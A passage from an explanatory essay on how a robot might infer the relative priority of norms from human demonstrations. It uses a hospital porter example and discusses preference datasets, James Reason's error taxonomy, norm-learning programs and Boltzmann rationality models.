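The training method of one of the models, ReWiND, helps explain such mistakes. For frame t of a successful recording with T frames, the training target is t/T, which is 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. The training data also include artificial failures, made by altering successful recordings, with a target of zero. ReWiND therefore learns to recognize progress, but its training data include few real cases in which a robot makes progress and does something bad on the way.

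Selection can't be the whole explanation, because another of the models, GVL, uses the general-purpose model GPT-5 to score the video and was never trained on a set of robot successes. But examples of failure did help GVL. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, while adding videos of real failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use, though this figure is rather uncertain because those two categories had only 30 and 47 tasks.

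The robot could have lifted the lid without touching the bowl, so these failures were not norm conflicts. The experiment shows that a learner that has seen hardly any violations may underestimate how bad they are. A dataset without violations is even less suited to learning a priority, which requires comparing two kinds of violation.

### Features that vary together

Suppose the porter can walk through an open ward or around it. When the ward is busy, walking through it interrupts more examinations and also delays the porter more often, so more medicines are late. The table compares the two routes on four days for three porters, who give different weights p to an entry and q to a late medicine.

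| Day | Extra entries | Extra late medicines | Extra cost if p = 4, q = 1 | Extra cost if p = 2, q = 2 | Extra cost if p = 0, q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Thursday | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

From Monday to Wednesday, the number of late medicines is always twice the number of entries, a pattern statisticians call collinearity. The extra penalty for walking through the ward is then p + 2q for each entry, which is 6 for all three porters. A perfectly rational porter who cares about either norm would always walk around the ward on those days, which reveals nothing about the ratio of p to q. If the porter sometimes made mistakes, even a robot that could work out the exact extra penalty from their frequency would learn only that p + 2q = 6. To learn the ratio, it needs a day like Thursday,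 when the number of late medicines isn't twice the number of entries.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still increases the amount of data needed. In a linear regression on two features, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1 / (1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.9, the learner needs about 5 times as much data for the same precision, and with 0.99 it needs about 50 times as much.

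Collinearity can also make a genuine trade-off misleading. If the same bad-tempered doctor carries out every examination, the porter may wait outside to protect the patient's privacy or to avoid being shouted at. A robot could then estimate only the combined weight of the two motives from the recordings. If it attributes all of that weight to privacy, it will overestimate how long the porter would wait when a friendlier doctor is on duty.

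Transport economists face the same problem when they study the trips people actually make. They want to know the value of travel time, which is how much money a traveler would give up to save an hour. It is the weight of time divided by the weight of cost, the same kind of ratio as the porter's. But the longer of two routes usually takes both more time and more fuel, so a traveler who avoids it may dislike delay, expense or both. A faster toll road is more informative because the traveler has to choose between saving time and saving money. Economists also use surveys in which they set the time and cost of each option so that the two don't rise together, but respondents are then choosing between hypothetical trips.

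### Detecting poorly taught features

A robot could try to find out which features its demonstrations failed to teach. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a test for this based on how much each feature varies between demonstrations. In its example, a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table always keeps the cup upright, but moves it past a laptop at very different distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

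The two explanations predict the same behavior. Merker and her colleagues assume that a person produces a course of behavior with probability proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …),

where φᵢ is the value of feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably the person attends to it while demonstrating. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behavior. It is zero for a person who doesn't care about the laptop, and also for a person who cares but pays no attention to it.

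The test therefore doesn't distinguish these two, and only looks for features that the person didn't consistently control. It first calculates the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. A variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another, so for comparison, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features, and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator attends to it and when they don't.

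The test then scores every possible set of neglected features by multiplying the probabilities of the observed variances by a prior, and it selects the set with the highest score. The prior is based on a language model's estimate of which features matter to the task.

In simulations, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then asked for up to five more about the features the test had flagged. It generally learned better rewards than a robot that asked about random features, and did almost as well as one that was told which features the demonstrator had neglected. A study with 12 people gives some support to the idea that demonstrations vary more on the features people neglect. When the robot named one feature it was unsure about, the participants' demonstrations varied more on the others.

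This test would not show that the porter's robot has failed to identify the priority. In a month without conflicts, the porter has no entries and no late medicines on any trip, so neither number varies. The test would probably indicate that the porter attended carefully to both norms. That may well be true, but it is consistent with any ratio between them.

A feature may also stay constant because it could not have varied in those surroundings. If no examinations take place on the porter's route, even a porter who ignores privacy will never walk in on one. Simulations of that route would then show the same variance whether or not the porter considers privacy, so the result would depend only on the prior.

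The test also treats the variances of different features as independent once it is known which features the demonstrator attended to, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice. In one simulation, the demonstrator ignored the height of the cup above the table, but the learned reward was good from the start. They suggest that attending to the other three features also happened to produce good heights. If attending to some features can keep neglected ones steady in this way, low variance is weaker evidence of attention than the test assumes.

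### Conflicts in preference data

Conflicts are easier to find in the data used to train language models. Much of this data records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) counted the conflicts in two such datasets, Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF and the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF about avoiding harm.

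They started with 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For each pair of responses, they asked the language model GPT-4o which response followed each principle better, or whether neither did. They asked with the responses in both orders and discarded cases where the order changed the answer. They sorted the pairs into three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other. In a conflict, at least two principles favor different responses. In an indifference, no principle favors either.

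| Dataset | Pairs in the test data | Consensus | Conflict | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2,354 | 50.7% | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16,422 | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% |

That makes roughly 380 conflicts in the first dataset and 2,200 in the second. These counts are hard to reconcile with the premise of ConflictScope, a tool that generates value conflicts because its developers consider them scarce in alignment data. By contrast, Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior* describes the principles as frequently in conflict. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, emphasizes that a large portion of the data falls under conflict or indifference. The two categories together make up 49.3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 60.9% in PKU-SafeRLHF, but most of those pairs are indifferences, which provide no evidence about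 priorities.

The disagreement is partly about what to count, because conflicts can be common in a dataset while a conflict between any two particular principles is rare. With 21 principles, there are 210 pairs. If each pair conflicted in one case in a thousand, independently of the others, about 19% of cases would contain at least one conflict. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "reject cruelty" and "support democracy" never conflict. The number of conflicts also depends on the list of principles. This list includes both putting the common good above individual preferences and putting individual liberty above collective welfare, which are bound to conflict.

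A conflict in this sense is also weaker than a norm conflict. In one of Buyl and colleagues' illustrations, an annotator picks the better of two answers to a user with a headache, either to take an aspirin or to see a doctor. The first answer is more helpful, and the second follows the principle of referring people to experts. The principles conflict only because the annotator has to choose between these two answers. A better answer could recommend an aspirin now and a doctor if the headache persists.

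This restriction helps with learning priorities. When the porter could go in, wait until two medicines were late, or change the order of the round, the porter changed the order, and the robot learned nothing about whether going in was worse than waiting. If someone had to choose between only those two options, the answer would show which they considered worse. An annotator can therefore face a trade-off in a situation where a demonstrator could avoid it. This largely explains how preference data can contain many useful conflicts even if ordinary behavior contains few.

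### Priorities hidden in the labels

Neither dataset records which response pairs involve a conflict between these 21 principles, or which principle determined the preference. HH-RLHF records only which response the annotator preferred. PKU-SafeRLHF also records which response is more helpful, which is safer and what kinds of harm each involves, so a learner can identify where helpfulness and safety favor different responses. Razeghi objects that a single better-or-worse label hides whether and how the annotator balanced one principle against another. The data can therefore contain many conflicts between most of these principles but few labeled examples of them.

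Buyl and colleagues reconstructed the missing information from GPT-4o's judgments. For every two principles, they calculated how often the annotator sided with each when the two disagreed. They then gave each principle a score, much as chess players get ratings from their wins and losses. If principle A has score a and principle B has score b, A prevails with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

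If A and the other principle have equal scores, each prevails half the time, and if A's score is higher by 1, A prevails 73% of the time. The scores also let us compare principles that never conflict directly, through others that conflict with both, as walking distance connected privacy and punctuality.

In HH-RLHF, the highest-ranked principles were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The lowest-ranked were helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech, which is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm. No principle always won or always lost against all the others.

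These scores don't take into account how much was at stake, so they are not weights in the sense used for the porter. Suppose an entry is 2.5 times as bad as a late medicine. Privacy always wins on a quiet ward, where each conflict involves one late medicine, and punctuality always wins on a busy ward, where each involves four. The same weights would therefore produce opposite rankings. "Be helpful" may likewise rank low partly because the dataset contains many cases in which a little help would do a lot of harm.

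Even so, reward models can learn much of the ranking from the unlabeled preferences. The researchers trained two reward models on each dataset and compared their rankings of the principles with the human one, on a scale from 0% for the same order to 100% for the reverse. The difference was between 14% and 21%. When the researchers used these reward models to train language models, the language models' rankings still differed from the human ones by between 44% and 71%, and were no closer to them than before the training.

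Annotators also chose against a consensus surprisingly often, in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of these may be GPT-4o's mistakes rather than the annotators', and others may reflect considerations missing from the 21 principles. The same thing presumably happens when principles conflict. Suppose an annotator always puts one principle above another, but 28.9% of the labels are reversed. The higher principle would appear to win only 71% of the time, a lead of 0.9, so a learner that treated every label as correct would infer a mild preference instead of an absolute priority.

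## What an observed violation can mean

Suppose the recordings do contain a conflict. A medicine is due in two minutes, but the curtain across the patient's doorway is closed because a doctor is examining the patient. The porter walks in. If the porter knew about the examination, one entry is at most as bad as one late medicine, so p ≤ q. But the porter may not have known, in which case the entry provides no information about the ratio between p and q.

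### Five readings of one entry

At least five explanations fit what the robot saw. The porter may have made a deliberate trade-off, knowing about the examination but deciding that a late medicine would be worse. The porter may have made an error by acting on a false belief about the situation (that a closed curtain means the patient is asleep), the norm (that it applies only on the surgical ward) or the consequences (that the medicine is insulin, when it is a vitamin tablet). The entry may also be noise, a slip such as going through the wrong door while distracted, which the porter would probably not repeat in the same situation.

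The norm may also have an exception here. For example, the hospital may let porters interrupt an examination to deliver urgent medicine. Or the porter may not accept the norm, and may walk in whenever it is convenient.

Safety researchers draw similar distinctions. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. Slips and lapses are actions that do not go as planned, either because the person does the wrong thing (a slip) or forgets something (a lapse). A mistake is an action that goes as planned but follows an inadequate plan. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 makes a slip, and one who applies the wrong formula to adjust a dose makes a mistake. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), a later chapter of the same book, adds violations, which are usually deliberate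 departures from a rule without any wish to do harm. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also divides human failures into unintended errors and deliberate violations.

In the porter example, every entry during an examination counts as a violation, whatever the porter intended. Reason uses the word more narrowly. His slips and lapses correspond to noise, and his mistakes to errors. Deliberate violations include trade-offs, exceptions and acts by people who reject the norm.

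One of Reason's examples of a lapse is a nurse who delivers a dose of medication late. If the porter forgot to deliver a dose on time while a doctor was examining the patient, the robot would see only that the medicine was late and the examination was not interrupted. It could easily conclude that the porter had put privacy ahead of timely medication.

A deliberate violation can also rest on a mistake. Reason describes how the operators at Chernobyl shut down one safety system after another to finish an electrical test, apparently without understanding the physics of the reactor. They broke the rules on purpose, but that doesn't show that they cared more about the test than about avoiding an explosion.

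### What each reading implies about priorities

The robot can infer the bound p ≤ q only if the porter was well informed and made a deliberate trade-off. If the porter wrongly thought that waiting would make three medicines late rather than one, the entry implies only p ≤ 3q, because the porter chose between the options as they seemed at the time. The entry implies no bound at all if it was a slip, or if the porter didn't know about the examination or thought that the norm didn't apply on that ward.

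People sometimes violate a norm for reasons that don't involve another norm. James Reason distinguishes routine violations, which save effort, from optimizing violations, which serve personal goals such as excitement. If the porter pushes through the curtain because the other corridor is longer, the robot can infer an upper limit on the weight the porter gives privacy relative to the extra walking, but it learns nothing about punctuality.

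Situational violations, which people commit because they can't get the job done otherwise, are closer to norm conflicts. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons that an engine was pushing together. Some wagons had such short shackles that a shunter could connect them only at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed. The shunter had to break the rule or leave the wagons uncoupled, so a deliberate choice to step in is some evidence of priorities. But Reason adds that people often discover that the forbidden way is easier and make a habit of it, so a shunter who has stepped in many times may no longer be weighing the rule against the job.

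An entry permitted by an exception to the norm isn't a violation, so it doesn't determine the ratio. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, everyone was supposed to gather near the galley under the emergency procedure, but the galley lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died, while a group of divers went down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. It would be odd to conclude that the divers gave emergency procedures a low weight, since the procedure didn't fit the emergency.

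Exceptions are hard to tell from trade-offs. A porter who goes through the curtain during an examination to deliver insulin may believe that porters are allowed to interrupt with urgent medicines, or that interrupting is bad but delivering an urgent medicine late is worse. The porter has a reason to leave the pharmacy earlier or take a short detour to avoid interrupting only in the second case. A robot that mistakes an exception for a trade-off will therefore go to needless trouble to avoid interrupting, while one that mistakes a trade-off for an exception will make interruptions it could have avoided.

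If the porter rejects the privacy norm, p is close to zero. The robot could estimate this correctly and still learn the wrong priorities, since the hospital presumably wants it to follow those that staff and patients expect of each other. These still include privacy if everyone except the porter upholds the norm.

### Slips average out, but persistent errors don't

Take a conflict in which one of the two norms prevails, and give each norm an even chance of being the one. Let e be the slip rate, which is the probability that the porter does the opposite of what their priority implies, in either direction. After one entry, Bayes' theorem gives

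P(punctuality prevails) = 0.5(1 − e) / (0.5(1 − e) + 0.5e) = 1 − e.

If e is 0.05, a single entry makes it 95% likely that punctuality prevails. If e is 0.4, the figure is only 60%.

More observations solve this problem as long as the slips are independent. Each entry multiplies the odds in favor of punctuality by (1 − e)/e, and each wait divides them by the same number. With e at 0.4, the factor is 1.5, so ten entries in a row bring the odds to about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. If the porter goes in only 60 times out of 100, the surplus of 20 entries still gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1. The calculation assumes that the robot knows e, which it can't simply infer from the same choices.

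A false belief usually lasts from one trip to the next. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the porter takes a closed curtain to mean a sleeping patient, and ignore slips. If punctuality prevails, the porter goes in whatever the curtain means. If privacy prevails, the porter goes in only because of the misreading, but then does so every time. The probability of seeing nothing but entries is therefore 1 in one case and 0.2 in the other, however many entries there are:

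P(punctuality prevails) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83.

The table compares this with a porter who has a fresh 0.2 chance of misreading the curtain on each trip.

| Entries in a row | Fresh chance of misreading on each trip | Same reading on every trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 10 | more than 0.9999 | 0.83 |

The first entry also raises the probability that the porter misreads curtains from 0.2 to 0.33, and further entries don't change it. A robot that treats a persistent error as independent slips would become almost certain after three entries, without good reason.

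Watching other porters helps if each forms their own idea of what the curtain means. If three such porters share the same priority, three entries raise the probability to 0.99. But Reason argues that errors are not random and that some situations keep producing the same error in different people. British studies of trains that passed red signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a large share of the cases, which suggests badly placed signals more than careless drivers. If the curtain misleads every porter in the building, the probability could still be 0.83 after the robot has watched all of them.

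Some errors fade as the person gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning to act well. In one version, the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning roughly that their average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks toward zero over time. In another, their behavior gradually approaches the best policy, apart from some remaining randomness. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

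This suggests that the porter's robot should give the last week of the month more weight than the first. This helps only if the porter has a chance to learn. If the patients behind the curtain are too polite to complain, the porter may keep misreading curtains for years.

### How people interpret each other's mistakes

People cope with this ambiguity all the time, and the ability seems to appear early. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2006 study by Warneken and Tomasello as evidence that 18-month-old infants allow for other people's errors when inferring their goals, and so can help them.

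Alanqary and colleagues built a computer model of this ability. In the model, a person can go wrong by briefly confusing the goal with a similar one, planning only a few steps ahead, or carrying out an action that wasn't in the plan. The model then infers the goal that best explains the observed actions.

In one experiment, participants watched a simulated agent move through a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors that opened with single-use keys. In one scene, the agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without fetching the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second door. The participants recognized that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never get there. The model made the same inference. A simpler model, which allows only for random errors in single actions, shifted toward the yellow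 gem because the agent could still reach that one.

In another experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When it spelled "paer", people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The simpler model favored "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all the scenes, the full model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. The simpler model did slightly better in scenes where the agent's only errors were in single actions.

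In the block experiment, people noticed 70% of the mistakes but correctly identified errors in single actions only 20% of the time. That was enough for inferring goals, since "paer" is visibly not a word. A porter's entry doesn't show whether it was a mistake, because the medicine arrives on time whether the porter weighed up the two norms or misread the curtain. The robot needs to distinguish these two cases.

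*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is closer to the porter's case because it is about inferring what a person prefers. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that treats every departure from the person's preferences as random noise would infer that this person values smoking.

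Their model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, which it represents as hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The model computes how well each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation explains the person's route through a small town.

In one test, the person ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. The cafe visit involved a long detour, which makes sense for someone who prefers the cafe and wants to avoid walking past the donuts. The model assigned a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, even though they ate at the donut store more often. Of 50 human participants, 54% agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so participants could have been evenly split. The result is therefore weak evidence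 that people infer a preference for the cafe, but it does suggest that they don't simply count visits.

People's explanations of a choice depended heavily on what they already knew about the person. In two experiments with almost the same route, Evans and colleagues showed participants someone who headed for a cafe but ate at a donut store on the way. Participants who had seen the person choose the cafe twice before, and who were told that the person knew the town, favored temptation as the explanation. Those without this background more often wrote that the person didn't know about a closer donut store, or liked this one better.

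Temptation doesn't fit neatly into the five readings. The porter who cuts through the curtain to get to lunch sooner knows about the examination and understands the norm, but may still be acting against a priority they hold and would defend. Like a persistent error, temptation can recur on every trip.

### Evidence that separates the readings

The robot can also look at what happens before and after the entry, and on other days. The table shows what it should expect under each reading, assuming the porter who makes the errors and slips puts privacy first.

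| Reading | Goes in when nothing is urgent | On finding the doctor there | Makes an effort to avoid entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | No | Delivers the medicine | Yes |
| Misread curtain | Yes | Backs out | Yes, when aware of an examination |
| Slip | Rarely | Backs out | Yes |
| Exception for urgent medicines | No | Delivers the medicine | Not with urgent medicines |
| Norm not accepted | Yes | Delivers the medicine | No |

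Observing the same person when less is at stake can resolve an ambiguity that repeated observations of the urgent case leave open. Suppose the porter, who went in every time a medicine was about to be late, waits outside the same closed curtain on a quiet afternoon. A porter who took the curtain to mean a sleeping patient would have gone in, so the wait rules out that misreading. If we still ignore slips, the probability that punctuality prevails in the urgent case rises from 0.83 to 1. This one wait is more informative than a thousand further entries. It is an exception to the rule that behavior without conflict gives no evidence about priorities, because although it would give none by itself, it helps us interpret the entries.

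What the porter could see or hear matters for the same reason. If the curtain was open, or a nurse had just said the doctor was inside, the porter can't have thought the patient was merely asleep. To use this evidence, the robot has to track what the porter could see and hear from where the porter stood, not just what the robot could see and hear itself.

The timing of a correction helps to tell a slip from a deeper error. In an example from Alanqary and colleagues, someone who turns back for their keys after one step out of the house seems to have made a slip, while someone who first walks all the way to the bus stop seems to have had a faulty plan. Similarly, a porter who backs out at once on seeing the doctor wasn't making a trade-off, but one who walks up to the bed and hands over the medicine probably was.

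An apology suggests that the porter accepts the norm and doesn't think an exception applies, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because people apologize for deliberate acts as well as for accidents. One of Reason's categories is for people who rightly break a rule that doesn't fit the situation but still feel uneasy about it.

The effort a porter puts into complying is better evidence that the porter accepts a norm. If a porter takes a 400-meter detour on Monday to avoid an examination, a violation on Tuesday doesn't mean the porter has rejected the privacy norm. The robot might also compare the porter's behavior with and without a supervisor nearby, but this may reveal less than expected. Reason reports a study of 182 workers on a North Sea platform in which supervision and punishment accounted for only 20% of the variation in rule-breaking. Four other factors, including the workers'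 confidence in their own skill and their opportunities to work differently, accounted for 64%.

Finally, the robot can ask people why they violated a norm. Reason lists different explanations that petrochemical workers gave for the same observable behavior, not following written procedures. Some said that the job wouldn't get done if they followed the procedure to the letter, which suggests a trade-off or an exception. Some didn't know that the procedure existed, or assumed that they knew what was in it, which are errors about the norm. Others preferred to rely on their own skill and experience, which sounds more like rejection.

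Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018), in *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, asked similar questions in a setting close to the porter's. They interviewed 24 people working in British pharmacies about times they had deliberately broken a procedure, and collected 31 cases. They classed 14 as routine, 4 as optimizing, 8 as situational and 5 as exceptional, meaning they arose in rare or emergency circumstances. So even among acts that people said were deliberate, only 13 were situational or exceptional, the two kinds that most resemble a norm conflict.

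In one of the exceptional cases, staff dispensed controlled drugs past their expiry date to a patient who urgently needed end-of-life care. This was a very clear trade-off between the expiry rule and the patient's need. Other cases would mislead an observer. A pharmacist kept quiet about an error with a controlled drug because the area manager had said not to report it, so the silence reflected the manager's priorities. Another time, with patients waiting in line and reaching over the counter, the same pharmacist deliberately skipped the full accuracy check and accidentally handed out 500-milligram tablets of metformin, a diabetes drug, instead of 850-milligram ones.

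One weakness of stated reasons is that people give them afterward. A dispenser who had mixed an antibiotic without measuring the water properly later explained that the shop had been noisy, the child sick and the mother upset, and said they wouldn't do it again now that they had thought about it. The robot then has to choose between the priorities the dispenser acted on under pressure and the ones they stated after reflection.

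### When norm learners misread behavior

Existing programs for learning norms mostly ignore these distinctions. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a learner that starts with every possible obligation and removes those that people don't fulfill. In the basic version, a single violation removes an obligation permanently. An extended version counts the cases for and against each norm and keeps the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

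A learner that counts violations can tolerate occasional slips, but it can't distinguish a low-priority norm from one that doesn't exist. Suppose the threshold is a ratio of 10 on-time deliveries to each late one, and the porter delivers 90 medicines on time and 10 late, all 10 because of examinations. The ratio is only 9, so the learner infers that no norm requires medicines to be delivered on time. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that a rational person may break a norm when they gain more than they lose by doing so, but leave this for future work.

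Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, found a similar problem with a more sophisticated learner, which assigns probabilities to 68 possible norms. It observed three simulated agents who followed five of these norms in a world with apple trees and a river that needed cleaning. One norm obliged farmers to pay the agents who cleaned the river. This was often difficult, because a farmer had to chase the cleaner to deliver the payment in apples. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4, although it had learned most of the others. The researchers think it often mistook a norm that was hard to satisfy for one that didn't exist.

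A robot could make the same mistake in the hospital. If slow elevators often make medicines arrive late, the robot may conclude that lateness doesn't matter to the porter. To avoid this mistake, it would have to consider what the porter was able to do and notice that the porter was running.

The learner also made the opposite mistake, inferring a false norm that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The agents had never broken this rule because their regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. When all five norms were in force, the learner found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. Some of the rest were logical variants of the real ones.

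Large language models make related mistakes. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a model into a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as a ban on leaving by a certain door. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X appears on that agent for one step. The model has 200 steps to work out the norm and must then complete tasks without breaking it. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of episodes in a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm.

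The researchers then took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit that never drew a red X. The model's record stayed perfect on six norms. It got worse on the other two, which both forbid a door, and where the other agents' habit was to pause after every step. In one of these cases, the model took the pauses as signs of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. The habit misled the model about what the agents were trying to do, but the model wasn't simply imitating them, since it never named the habit itself as the norm.

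The red X should have prevented this, because it distinguishes a norm from a habit that nobody enforces. But the models made little use of what happened to others. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but only a penalty for one of its own moves led it to drop the rule. A robot that learns from a porter has to rely almost entirely on the kind of evidence that the model ignored. If the porter walks in on examinations week after week and neither doctors nor patients object, the robot has good reason to suspect an exception.

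## Models of how rationally the demonstrator acts

The odds in the last section depended on a slip rate that the robot could not work out from the porter's choices alone. To get one, it needs a rationality model, which is an assumption about how a demonstrator's priorities produce behavior, including mistakes. Under one such model, perfect rationality, a month of trips without trade-offs left the ratio between the privacy weight p and the punctuality weight q completely undetermined. Under another common model, the same kind of trips yield an exact ratio, which may be wrong.

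Any model the robot uses will be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. The important question for the porter's robot is which errors in its model would lead it to infer the wrong priority.

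### The Boltzmann formula

Boltzmann rationality is the usual model for people who make mistakes. The probability that the porter chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(−β × cost(a)) / Σ exp(−β × cost(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options b. In tasks with many steps, the cost of an option includes the costs to be expected later. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the porter chooses cheaper options. If β is 0, the porter chooses at random, and as β grows, the porter approaches perfect rationality. When there are only two options and their costs differ by Δ, the formula becomes

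P(worse option) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

In the last section, the slip rate e was the same for serious and minor mistakes. Here, the porter makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The table shows how often a porter with a privacy weight of 5 and a punctuality weight of 1 would walk in on an examination.

| Medicines late if the porter waits | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% | less than 0.1% |
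| 4 | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 62% | 73% | 95% |

Choices alone don't separate β from the size of the weights. A porter with weights of 10 and 2 and a β of 0.5 behaves exactly like one with weights of 5 and 1 and a β of 1. This doesn't matter here, because the robot only needs the ratio of the weights.

### Learning weights from needless mistakes

Suppose the robot discards every trip with a trade-off. On the remaining trips, the porter could have kept both norms with no downside but sometimes didn't. The porter walks in on an examination 12% of the time when coming back later has no downside, and delivers a medicine late 2% of the time when being late has no benefit.

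A needless entry costs p and a needless delay costs q, so the Boltzmann formula gives

βp = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.99

βq = ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.89.

Dividing one by the other cancels β and makes punctuality appear to weigh 1.95 times as much as privacy. A robot that used this ratio would walk in on an examination to deliver a single medicine on time.

The robot can get a ratio even though it has never seen the porter choose between the norms, because the formula treats the frequency of a mistake as a measure of how bad it is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove this for someone who chooses between an action worth some positive amount θ and an action worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the valuable action, so an observer learns nothing about the size of θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different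 for every θ, so an observer who knows β and this probability can calculate θ exactly.

The porter's robot can estimate the ratio without knowing β because it assumes that β is the same for both norms. It also needs a lot of data, because a good porter makes few mistakes. If the 2% came from two late medicines in 100 opportunities, one more late medicine would lower the ratio from 1.95 to 1.74, and one fewer would raise it to 2.31.

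### Measuring attention instead of priority

The assumption of a single β is doubtful, because a porter can easily overlook a closed curtain, but there is a clock in every corridor. Suppose the porter actually considers an entry twice as bad as a late medicine, with weights of 2 and 1. The porter will still make the same mistakes if β is about 1 for privacy and 3.89 for punctuality. The robot would then interpret a difference in how noticeable curtains and clocks are as a difference in priority.

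As with the coffee cup and the laptop in Merker and her colleagues' example, the behavior reveals only the product of β and the weight. In an extreme case, the porter overlooks 12% of the curtains and never knowingly walks in. The 12% then shows only that p is more than zero.

Letting β vary is more realistic. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s) that can differ between states, which allows for a porter who is careless near curtains and careful near clocks. But if the robot has to estimate this function from the same needless mistakes, any pair of positive weights fits the data equally well, because β can be adjusted in each situation to offset a change in the weights. The robot needs outside information about β before it can learn the weights.

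One way to tell oversights from a lack of concern is to change how noticeable something is. If the hospital puts a warning light over the doors of rooms where a doctor is examining someone, and the porter's needless entries fall from 12% to 2%, the porter presumably hasn't started caring more about privacy, so most of the earlier entries must have been oversights.

The robot can also compare situations with different stakes. If the porter could needlessly deliver two medicines late instead of one, the Boltzmann formula predicts this only 0.04% of the time, because the log-odds double. A porter who forgets to look at the clock on 2% of trips will still be late on 2% of them.

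A conflict is an even better test. With βp at 1.99 and βq at 3.89, the formula predicts that the porter will walk in 87% of the time when one entry would prevent one late medicine. Three waits in a row would then have a probability of only about 0.2%, so if the porter does wait three times in a row, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. A few conflicts can therefore refute a ratio that the robot inferred from hundreds of trips without them.

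### When irrationality helps

Mistakes can also be informative when they aren't random. Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality by altering the equation that a rational planner uses to calculate the value of each action. Some of these people were optimistic, some overestimated their control over events, and some thought only a few steps ahead. The researchers placed them in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, and used Bayes' theorem to infer the rewards from their behavior.

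When the observer knew the type and degree of irrationality, seven of the eight types could make inference more accurate than it was with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a model of loss aversion. Extreme irrationality, however, often made inference worse. This fits the Boltzmann formula, in which a person's choices carry no information about rewards if β is 0.

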